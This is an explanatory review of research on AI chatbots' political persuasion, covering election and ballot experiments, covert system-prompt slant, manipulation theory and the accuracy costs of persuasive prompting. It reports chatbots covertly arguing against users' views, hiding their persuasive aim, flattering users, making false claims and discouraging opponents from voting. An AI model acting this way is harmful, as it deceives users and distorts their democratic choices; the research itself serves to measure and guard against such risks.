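# AI, political persuasion and the case for honest, even-handed assistants

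## How could AI change what voters believe?

Political persuasion by artificial intelligence (AI) is when AI systems change what people think about candidates, parties and policies, and how they vote. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing and can therefore write articles, answer questions and hold a conversation. An AI assistant is a language model that a company offers to the public as a conversational helper, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. Researchers who test them usually call them chatbots. About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, and 24% used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*.

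### Media that AI makes, and advice that people ask for

AI reaches voters partly through media, including articles, posts, images, video, and fake accounts that pose as real people. AI does work that once took copywriters, film crews or paid commenters, and voters see the results in their feeds or inboxes without having asked for them. Campaigns have also reportedly begun using AI to chat with voters by text message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites an NPR report on political texting and a case study from a Wisconsin Supreme Court election.

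The other channel is advice, where a person asks an assistant a question and reads the answer. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He had it list the races, told it that he usually votes Republican unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and discussed the Senate candidates' records on the issues he cared about. Few people do this so far. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults used chatbots for information about those elections. Of that group, 76% wanted candidates' positions and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to the local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for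 election information* (2026). That 40% is roughly 3% of all adults.

A post from a stranger has to compete for attention, and readers have some reason to distrust it. Someone who asks an assistant a question has already chosen the topic and is ready to listen, but the assistant has little chance to influence their politics until politics comes up. Someone searching for a web page may also see an AI-written summary above the links, without having asked an assistant anything. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes.

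### Three sources of influence

Outsiders such as a campaign, a foreign intelligence service, a lobby group or one person with a laptop can use AI to influence what voters believe. They do not need a leading company's best model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave a small model that anyone can download extra training aimed at persuasion, which made it about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

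Persuasion can also come from whoever controls an assistant, either the company that runs it or a government with power over that company. The controller can change what the assistant tells every user at once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) open *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* with a crude case from May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. They expect a company's motives to follow its interests. For their own experiment they chose universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, partly because a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive has studied it as a response to job losses from AI, whereas AI companies have no comparable stake in abortion.

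Training can also leave a model with habits that favour one side, even if nobody intended it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies to matching requests about left-wing and right-wing subjects. It found systematic differences in how many caveats the replies included, how forcefully they made each claim and how much help they gave. The order of clauses also matters: a speech that "was well received but contained controversial claims" sounds worse than one that "contained controversial claims but was well received". Any one of these choices is defensible, and the pattern shows only across many replies. Such a comparison can establish that a slant exists, but not whether a developer intended it.

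### Persuasion and manipulation

Most of this research uses "persuasion" to mean any communication meant to change what someone believes or does, whether its methods are fair or not. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) calls persuasion legitimate and central to democratic discourse, but dangerous under particular conditions, such as foreign interference or large-scale misinformation. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, often while hiding its aim.

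The boundary can be hard to draw. For example, a voter asks an assistant about a rent-control measure on the ballot. The company behind the assistant opposes the measure and has instructed the assistant to argue against it. The assistant replies with eight facts, all of them true and all counting against rent control, and doesn't disclose that it is trying to persuade.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. They consider an influence covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons that a person can evaluate.

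The eight facts are reasons of that kind, which supports calling the reply persuasion. But the voter can't see the facts left off the list or the instruction that kept them off. It is less clear whether the reply also exploits a weakness. If it does, the weakness is most likely the habit of taking a helpful answer as a fair sample of the evidence. Susser and colleagues do not consider nutrition labels manipulative, because the labels influence people openly, through information alone, and help them make a more informed decision. The rent-control list is as accurate as a label, but it does not work openly or help the voter make a more informed decision.

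Other accounts of manipulation mostly support the same conclusion. The entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018), revised in 2026, sorts theories of manipulation into three rough families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. The list doesn't pressure anyone, but it does fit the trickery account, since true sentences may leave the voter with the false belief that all the evidence points one way. It also fits a version of the hidden-influence view in which the intention must be concealed, because the assistant passes for an adviser while it works as an advocate. Critics of hidden-influence theories object that nagging and guilt trips are done openly and still count as manipulation. That objection shows that the definition omits some cases, but it doesn't excuse concealed influence.

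An assistant has to select facts, because it cannot list every fact about rent control and something must come first. A company might offer this as a defence, but it does not license the company to select in secret for its own ends. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another. If one of them uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes, the shove is still deliberate, even though some bumping was inevitable.

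If the voter had asked for the strongest case against rent control, the same eight facts in the same order would be ordinary persuasion, not manipulation. Whether a reply is manipulative therefore depends on its wording and also on what the reader has reason to believe about its purpose.

Unintended slant is harder to classify. Phan and colleagues call it manipulation, but Susser and colleagues do not count it, because their definition requires intention. The philosopher Michael Klenk, whose view the encyclopedia summarises, defines manipulation as negligent influence, exerted without regard to whether it reveals good reasons to the person influenced. That definition might cover a developer that never checked its assistant for political slant.

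### What shapes an assistant's answer

Several layers stand between a voter's question and the reply, and different people can alter each of them.

1. **Training text.** A model begins by learning to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, the collection ran to about 15.6 trillion fragments, by the figures in Hackenburg and colleagues. Arguments that are common in the collection come easily to the model, and rare ones may come out thin or garbled.
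2. **Post-training.** The developer then trains the model to behave as an assistant: when to answer, when to decline, how much to hedge, what tone to take. This stage can matter more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in post-training, and the newer one moved people 3.5 points further on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement.
3. **Reward model.** This is a separate model that scores possible replies. Developers use the scores during post-training to reinforce the better replies, or use them afterwards to pick one reply from a batch. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn their system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. A reward model can favour other qualities just as well: Phan and colleagues rewarded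 balance and substance.
4. **System prompt.** The operator gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, and users do not normally see them. Velez and colleagues used a system prompt to make a chatbot argue against each user's view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Changing this layer takes a text editor and no retraining.
5. **Web search.** Many assistants look up pages and build the answer from what they find, so the choice of sources becomes part of the answer. This layer is open to outsiders, who can publish pages in the hope that an assistant will retrieve them.

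The user's words also shape the reply. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces a person's existing leanings. This would be a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Batista also pointed out that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources. Someone who notices a slanted answer can therefore seldom tell whether the training, the choice of sources or their own wording caused it.

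### How to read a persuasion experiment

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from randomised experiments. Researchers ask participants how far they agree with a political statement, then randomly assign them either to talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them or to join a control group. The control group either has no persuasive conversation or chats about something harmless, such as impressions of autumn in the study by Velez and colleagues. Afterwards everyone answers the question again. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, party and everything else, apart from chance differences, so a clear gap between their final answers is due to the conversation.

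In a hypothetical experiment, both groups start at an average of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The group that talked with the persuasive chatbot ends at 59 and the control group at 51. The effect is 8 points rather than 9, because the control group rose by a point without any persuasion.

Researchers report effects in two units. A percentage point is a step on a 0-to-100 scale. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are, which lets readers compare studies that used different scales. For example, Velez and colleagues found that a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on their five-point scale. They then treated one of their questions as a ballot measure, counting supporters as votes in favour and everyone else as votes against, and found that the same conversation shifted this imaginary vote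 by 21 percentage points.

These 21 points are a share of people, whereas the 8 points in the invented example are an average movement along a scale. An average shift of 8 points could come from many people who each became slightly less sure but never changed sides. Comparisons with older methods can also mix different measures. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a realistic estimate of less than one percentage point for the effect of political advertising on votes, whereas most chatbot experiments measure attitudes.

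Researchers also report a margin of uncertainty. The effect of 0.36 had a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.41, which is well above zero. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

Even a precise estimate of how persuasive a chatbot is in an experiment can mislead about its effect on elections. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) draws on the political scientist John Zaller's point that persuasion has two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A typical experiment pays participants to sit through the conversation, so it measures whether they accept the message but not whether they would otherwise have received it. Field experiments can measure both steps if they count everyone assigned to the persuasive chatbot, including people with whom it never raised the subject.

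### Steered votes and a flattened debate

One of the two fears driving the public argument is that somebody will use AI to steer votes. Vargiu and Nai ask who controls the capacity to persuade, and note that modest shifts can decide close races. If a million people vote and the result is 505,000 to 495,000, a tie would require only 5,000 voters, or half of one per cent, to change sides. A company with many millions of users, or a government able to pressure that company, might look for those voters without saying so.

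The other fear is that AI could change the debate itself. Students, journalists and policy staff already use language models in their work, as Phan and colleagues observe, and small biases could compound across millions of readers. Even without bias, heavy reliance on a few similar models might narrow the range of arguments, claims and styles in circulation, which researchers call homogenisation. This could happen without changing anyone's opinion. For example, a thousand constituents could each keep their own view of rent control and still send their representative letters built on the same few points.

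## How far can a chatbot move a voter in an experiment?

Two studies in Nature and Science in December 2025 measured how far chatbots can move voters. In the Nature study, chatbots argued for candidates in real elections. In the Science study, they argued about hundreds of policy issues, and the researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions. Conversations shorter than ten minutes typically moved opinions by several points, and in some groups by more than ten points.

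### Candidates and a ballot measure

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, recruited 2,306 US citizens about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that the researchers had randomly set to favour one candidate, and then rated their preference again. The researchers instructed the bots to be respectful and factual. Participants knew that the bot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

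AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. But Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* puts the shift towards Trump at more than two points. On either figure, the pro-Trump bot had the smaller effect.

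Those numbers compare people with their own earlier answers. The study's main test compares the two randomly assigned groups, since every participant talked with a bot that favoured one of the candidates. People who talked with the pro-Trump bot ended 2.88 points closer to Trump than people who talked with the pro-Harris bot, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.02 to 3.74. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

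The gap between opposing bots was much wider in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. It was 10.05 points between bots for Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and 9.94 between bots for Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. Each bot moved its own group by about 5 points on average, including people who already supported its candidate and had less room to move. Opposition voters moved by about 10 points, according to AIhub. A campaign with a single bot should therefore expect about half the gap across a mixed audience, and more among opponents. The experiments do not show why Canadians and Poles moved further than Americans, though Americans may have held firmer views of Harris and Trump.

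The largest shifts came in a test with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. Among the 193 who held no strong view, those whose bot argued for a yes vote ended 22.7 points more favourable than those whose bot argued for no. Strong opponents who talked to a bot arguing for yes ended 14.8 points higher than a control group, and strong supporters who talked to a bot arguing for no ended 5.6 points lower. These groups are small, and the interval for strong opponents runs from 6 to 24 points. Voters who have heard little about a proposal have fewer arguments to weigh against the bot's, which may be why opinions shifted more on the ballot measure than in a presidential race.

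The researchers in the US experiment also told the bots to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage opponents from voting, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Lin and colleagues found small increases in supporters' stated likelihood of voting, of 2.6 points with the pro-Trump bot and 2.4 points with the pro-Harris bot. Neither bot significantly reduced opponents' stated likelihood of voting.

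More than a month later, the researchers questioned the American participants again. They used a regression to predict each person's change from before the conversation to the follow-up, based on their change immediately after the conversation. The slope was 0.34, so about a third of the initial movement remained. If everyone who skipped the follow-up had lost the whole effect, the figure would be about a quarter.

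This method detects lasting change more easily than a new, direct comparison of the two groups, but it loses some of the protection of random assignment because people whose views changed a lot may differ from people whose views did not. In the direct comparison, an estimated 26% of the original gap in candidate preference remained, but the result was also consistent with no remaining gap.

### Model size, training and personal data

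In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three survey experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word persuasive message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

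Across all the models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training corresponded to 1.59 more points of persuasion, which could favor whoever can afford the biggest models. The estimate was similar, at 1.83 points, among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in a uniform way. Among models that companies had post-trained with their own undisclosed methods, it fell to 0.32 points, with an interval that included zero. For example, GPT-4o as released in March 2025 moved people 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both probably much larger, moved them 10.5 and 9.1.

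A reward model scored draft replies for their likely effect on the conversation. Using it to choose each reply added 2.32 points on open models, whose weights anyone can download, but only about 0.6 points on commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training the open models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

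Personal data helped even less, despite the common fear that AI will study each voter and tailor its arguments, a practice known as microtargeting. Hackenburg and colleagues tested several methods of personalisation, giving models a participant's initial opinion and reasons and, in later experiments, details such as age, gender, ideology and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Poland, when Lin and colleagues used bots that did not personalise their arguments, the gap between opposing bots shrank by a statistically insignificant 1.6 points.

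These results concern information a model has before the conversation starts. A person who argues with a chatbot soon reveals what they think and why, so even a chatbot with no prior information about them can answer their objections. Some of the benefit people expect from microtargeting may therefore arise in any conversation.

### Facts as the means of persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues also prompted the models to use different persuasion strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the participant's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

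The researchers attribute the models' persuasiveness to the number of claims they make in a conversation. They counted the statements that a fact-checker could test and found that prompts that produced more of them were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Earlier research on dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories had pointed to the same mechanism.

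The experiments by Lin and colleagues lend this some support. When the researchers told bots not to use facts or evidence, the gap between opposing bots fell from about 10 points to about 4 in Canada and about 2 in Poland. Without facts, the Polish bot for Nawrocki moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent.

Even so, the estimate of 0.30 points per claim may not hold for much larger numbers of claims, and it may not measure the effect of the claims alone. The researchers randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence can also change a reply's length, tone and structure, any of which might persuade. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be very weak or nearly perfect.

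Using the reward model with open models added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, a rough estimate of the resulting gain in persuasion is 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. The reward model must have selected for something besides the number of claims, such as better-chosen claims or a more engaging manner. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion.

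### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search score the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly.

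The table gives the change in persuasion and in the share of accurate claims for four other interventions.

| Intervention | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
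| Instruction to fabricate information (Llama-3.1-405B) | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The reward model and the newer version of GPT-4o both increased persuasion and reduced accuracy. But instructing the model to fabricate information produced more false claims without making it more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. This suggests that false claims are mostly a by-product of pushing a model to produce many supporting facts, because it runs out of true ones and keeps going. If so, a model that could draw on more true and relevant facts might be just as persuasive without the errors.

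The researchers also estimated the combined effect of all the persuasive choices. They selected the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt, training and personal data should have worked best. These conversations moved people 15.9 points on average, and moved those who had initially disagreed 26.5 points. The conversations contained about 22 claims each, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in an average conversation.

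### More errors on behalf of the right

Lin and colleagues found that bots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries where they ran election experiments. In the American experiment, the gap was widest at the start. The pro-Trump bot's opening message scored roughly 35 points lower for accuracy than the pro-Harris bot's on the researchers' fitted estimates, and the gap was under 10 points by the fourth message. Twelve other models produced the same kind of gap when the researchers had them answer the opening remarks of 400 participants.

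Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion exploits imbalances in what models have learned. A model's arguments for a candidate come from what people have written about that candidate. If the writing in favour of one side contains more false claims, or less detailed support for true ones, a bot arguing for that side will tend to repeat the errors or invent details to fill the gaps.

The scoring may also contribute to the gap, because the researchers used an AI model from the company Perplexity to judge accuracy. In their test on 207 news articles, a Perplexity model agreed with professional fact-checkers more closely than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The researchers also asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans about its verdicts on 80 of the bots' statements, and the average rater agreed with every verdict. That is reassuring, although people who have just read a verdict may be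 inclined to accept it.

Some of the study's own examples show that the scores measure balance as well as accuracy. A passage praising Harris's transparency and another praising Trump's integrity both scored 0 out of 100, largely because the scorer found them biased. A passage on Trump's support for school choice lost points for leaving out criticism of the policy. This penalty should fall on both sides, since both bots were advocates, but the size of the gap may not depend only on how many false things each bot said.

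### Newer models and campaign advertisements

Only one of the two December 2025 studies, by Lin and colleagues, compared chatbots with political advertising, and it did so indirectly, using estimates from older research. Chen, Kalla and Le tested chatbots and an advertisement side by side in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They ran two experiments with a total of 19,145 Americans and seven models released in 2025. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video arguing for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, and others discussed the question with a chatbot. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

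A second comparison, on opposition to a $15 minimum wage, is less reliable. A technical fault replaced the video advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers took an estimate of its effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for the new participants. The adjusted estimate was 5.9 points, against 13.6 for the chatbots. In both comparisons, the chatbots also had far more time to persuade people. A typical conversation ran to seven turns and included over 600 words from the model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that chatbots were also more persuasive than both ordinary people and elite competitive debaters.

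In November 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested newer models on people who disagreed with the position the model was arguing for. After subtracting the change in a placebo group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the answers of 18.7% of participants, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. These combined figures are highly uncertain, but the models ranked in the same order on both issues. The models almost never refused to persuade, though in one conversation Claude declined and discussed both sides instead.

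All four models moved people further towards the Democratic position than towards the Republican one. They may be better at arguing for Democratic positions, or the participants who started out opposed to those positions may have been easier to move. The design cannot separate these explanations.

Chen, Kalla and Le partly contradict the earlier work on the value of facts. They used the same information prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues and found no overall benefit. GPT-5 was less persuasive with that prompt, with an effect of 11.0 points compared with 20.4 for a plain instruction to persuade. GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in August. Claude and Grok were somewhat more persuasive with the information prompt, but the differences could be due to chance. The researchers also had an AI model rate the strategies used in 4,790 conversations. Explicit sources and numbers had almost no association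 with attitude change. Suggestions that the participant do something, such as call a state representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 made many of them when given the plain instruction.

Those associations do not prove causation, since a model may suggest action only when someone is already being persuaded. Chen, Kalla and Le also question the tests of Canadian and Polish bots that had to avoid facts, because forbidding facts may make a model worse at conversation generally. But their evidence covers only two familiar issues, and many Americans have probably already heard the main statistics on them. Facts might be more persuasive across 707 issues, many of them obscure. The safest conclusion is that information often helps a chatbot persuade, to a degree that depends on the model and probably on the subject.

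### From opinions to petitions

Changing an answer on an opinion scale commits a participant to nothing. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could also get people to act. They recruited 14,779 UK adults and assigned each to a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. After the conversation, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. The researchers counted only those who completed every step as having signed.

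In the first experiment, in September 2025, a persuasive conversation raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Participants also gave 8 pence more of their payment to the organisation behind the petition. A second experiment in March 2026, with newer models and different strategies, raised the share who signed by 19.7 points. These effects match or exceed many in earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing, although the earlier studies varied widely.

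The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for the petition, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine any of the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

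The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. But they had only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, and the eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, so they could easily have missed a modest correlation. The differences in who responded are more informative. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who did. Changing minds and getting sympathisers to act are different tasks for a campaign, and an experiment that measures only opinions will miss a chatbot's ability to do the second.

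Signing a petition is still a small act. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that, outside a paid survey, the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all, since even their least effective strategy worked well on the people who engaged.

### Slant that users are not told about

The petition experiments also differed from the election experiments because participants weren't told beforehand that the chatbot would try to persuade them. The researchers instructed the models not to reveal this aim, and told participants about it afterwards. The large effects show that concealed persuasion can work, but not whether concealment helped, because no comparison group had the same conversation with the aim disclosed. Other research has found that warnings can weaken persuasion, so the election experiments may understate how much a chatbot could persuade people who don't know its aim.

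A slanted assistant can influence people's opinions without arguing with them. Jakesch and colleagues began testing this with a writing aid before ChatGPT made chatbots familiar. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), they asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them an assistant, set to favour one side, that suggested text as they typed. Those people were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way.

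In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues asked participants to form opinions on political topics and divide a city budget while freely consulting a model with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. Those who used a slanted model tended to move towards its positions, even when they belonged to the opposite party. People who knew more about AI were somewhat less affected, but the relationship was weak.

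Both teams deliberately built in the slant, and an assistant with a milder, accidental lean might have less effect. They also measured influence within a single session, whereas Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week field experiment in which people used a chatbot for their own purposes.

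## How much political persuasion happens in ordinary use?

Survey experiments mostly measure whether people accept a persuasive message, because nearly everyone in them receives one. In ordinary use, a chatbot's average effect is roughly the share of users who receive a persuasive message multiplied by how far it moves them. If a persuasive conversation moves people by 10 points but only one user in a hundred has one, the average effect across all users is a tenth of a point.

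Velez and colleagues ran their field experiment in the summer of 2026 to measure receiving and accepting together.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice conversations and file uploads. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user chose Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants did small paid tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, to get used to the assistant. Their trust in it rose slightly during that time.

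The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 people, the assistant covertly argued against their existing view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 used an unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 did too, but finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in survey experiments. Everyone could earn $4 a week by holding at least ten conversations on any subject.

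The hidden instruction told the assistant to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and then to slip in one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came up, the assistant was to leave the subject alone.

After eight weeks, the people with the covertly persuasive assistant had moved 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale) towards the side it argued, compared with everyone who used the unmodified one. The single open conversation moved people 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far. On the imaginary ballot measure, the covert assistant shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

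The covert effect is hard to tell apart from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069. It is statistically significant on the researchers' preregistered test, which was only for movement in the intended direction. The interval for the ballot measure, from −1.6 to 3.7 points, easily includes zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks also showed no detectable effect, and no sign of one building up.

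### Few openings and short remarks

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see basic income mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. To give the subject more chances to come up, they added an economic news story and some suggested questions about money to the home screens of participants in all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention, and the subject had come up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

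This scarcity was partly due to the instruction, not just to what people talked about. By a classifier's estimate, participants had about 18 conversations each that offered an opening to mention basic income, and the assistant did so in 11% of them. A less cautious assistant could have raised it far more often, at a greater risk of discovery.

Scarcity explains only part of the weak result. Some mentions were neutral or hedged, so the researchers also counted people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The hidden instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected nobody else, the average effect on those people was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. If they had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the effect across the whole group would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18,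 more than five times the actual effect of 0.034.

Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief remark in a conversation about something else is a much weaker treatment. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Hearing more of these remarks did not seem to make them more persuasive. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the assistant would get for such remarks. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

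Timing may also have widened the gap. The survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but participants might have read a covert remark weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the same division gives an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, or about two-fifths of the open conversation's. Participants' choice of topics determined who was in this subgroup, so the figure is only suggestive. Another survey four weeks later would have shown how long the open conversation's effect lasted, but the researchers cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

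### Covert slant on a subject people are discussing

The models could persuade people about basic income. In a separate test with 1,000 people, a single dedicated conversation moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

A pilot on the same platform is more informative about hidden slant. In July, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, a hidden instruction told the assistant to argue that social media is good for mental health, to search the web for evidence of benefits, and not to volunteer any harms. For the other half, it asked for a balanced account. The slanted assistant moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, the effect had shrunk to a statistically insignificant 0.03.

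The pilot was not preregistered, and it paid people to discuss the subject. But it suggests that an undisclosed slant can work reasonably well when a conversation is already about the subject. One effect faded especially slowly. People who had talked with the slanted assistant were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations still appeared in most of the later surveys, up to eight weeks after the pilot. By leaving out the harms, the assistant may therefore have misled people about the state of the evidence as well as about social media.

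### The risk of being noticed

Even in the restrained version, participants in the covert group were more likely than those with the unmodified assistant to say that the assistant felt biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying this would risk losing customers, and that arguing more forcefully would increase the risk.

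The evidence for a commercial penalty is weaker than the evidence that people noticed. The covert group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Their reluctance showed up only in answers about the future. A user with years of saved conversations may put up with a faint sense of bias. The participants had also learned at sign-up that they might see persuasive information, which could have made them more alert than ordinary customers.

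### Limits in both directions

Several features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. The researchers expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also paid people to keep talking and steered everyone towards economic topics.

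Other features may have made persuasion harder. The assistant was instructed only through the system prompt, whereas a company could also use post-training to make a model more persuasive, or have it draw on biased sources. The instruction was deliberately mild and covered a single issue. A company that wanted to move its users generally to the left or right could try to do so in many more conversations, though it would also leave more evidence for auditors. Four weeks is also a short time to build the trust that someone may have in an assistant they use every day.

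The models followed the instruction to support basic income better than the instruction to oppose it. They brought up the policy more often when told to support it, and often began by acknowledging its benefits when told to oppose it. Opponents of the policy accordingly seemed to move more than supporters, by 0.057 standard deviations compared with 0.022. Someone who takes over an assistant by editing its instructions is still limited by the tendencies it learned in training.

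The participants were also unusual. Fewer than one in a thousand invitees enrolled, and those who took part were more Democratic and voted more often than registered voters in general.

### What one percentage point could do

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect this small could matter in a close election. Suppose a million people vote, and the result would be a tie if 5,000 of them switched sides. If half the voters used the same assistant and it led 1% of those users to switch, 5,000 votes would change.

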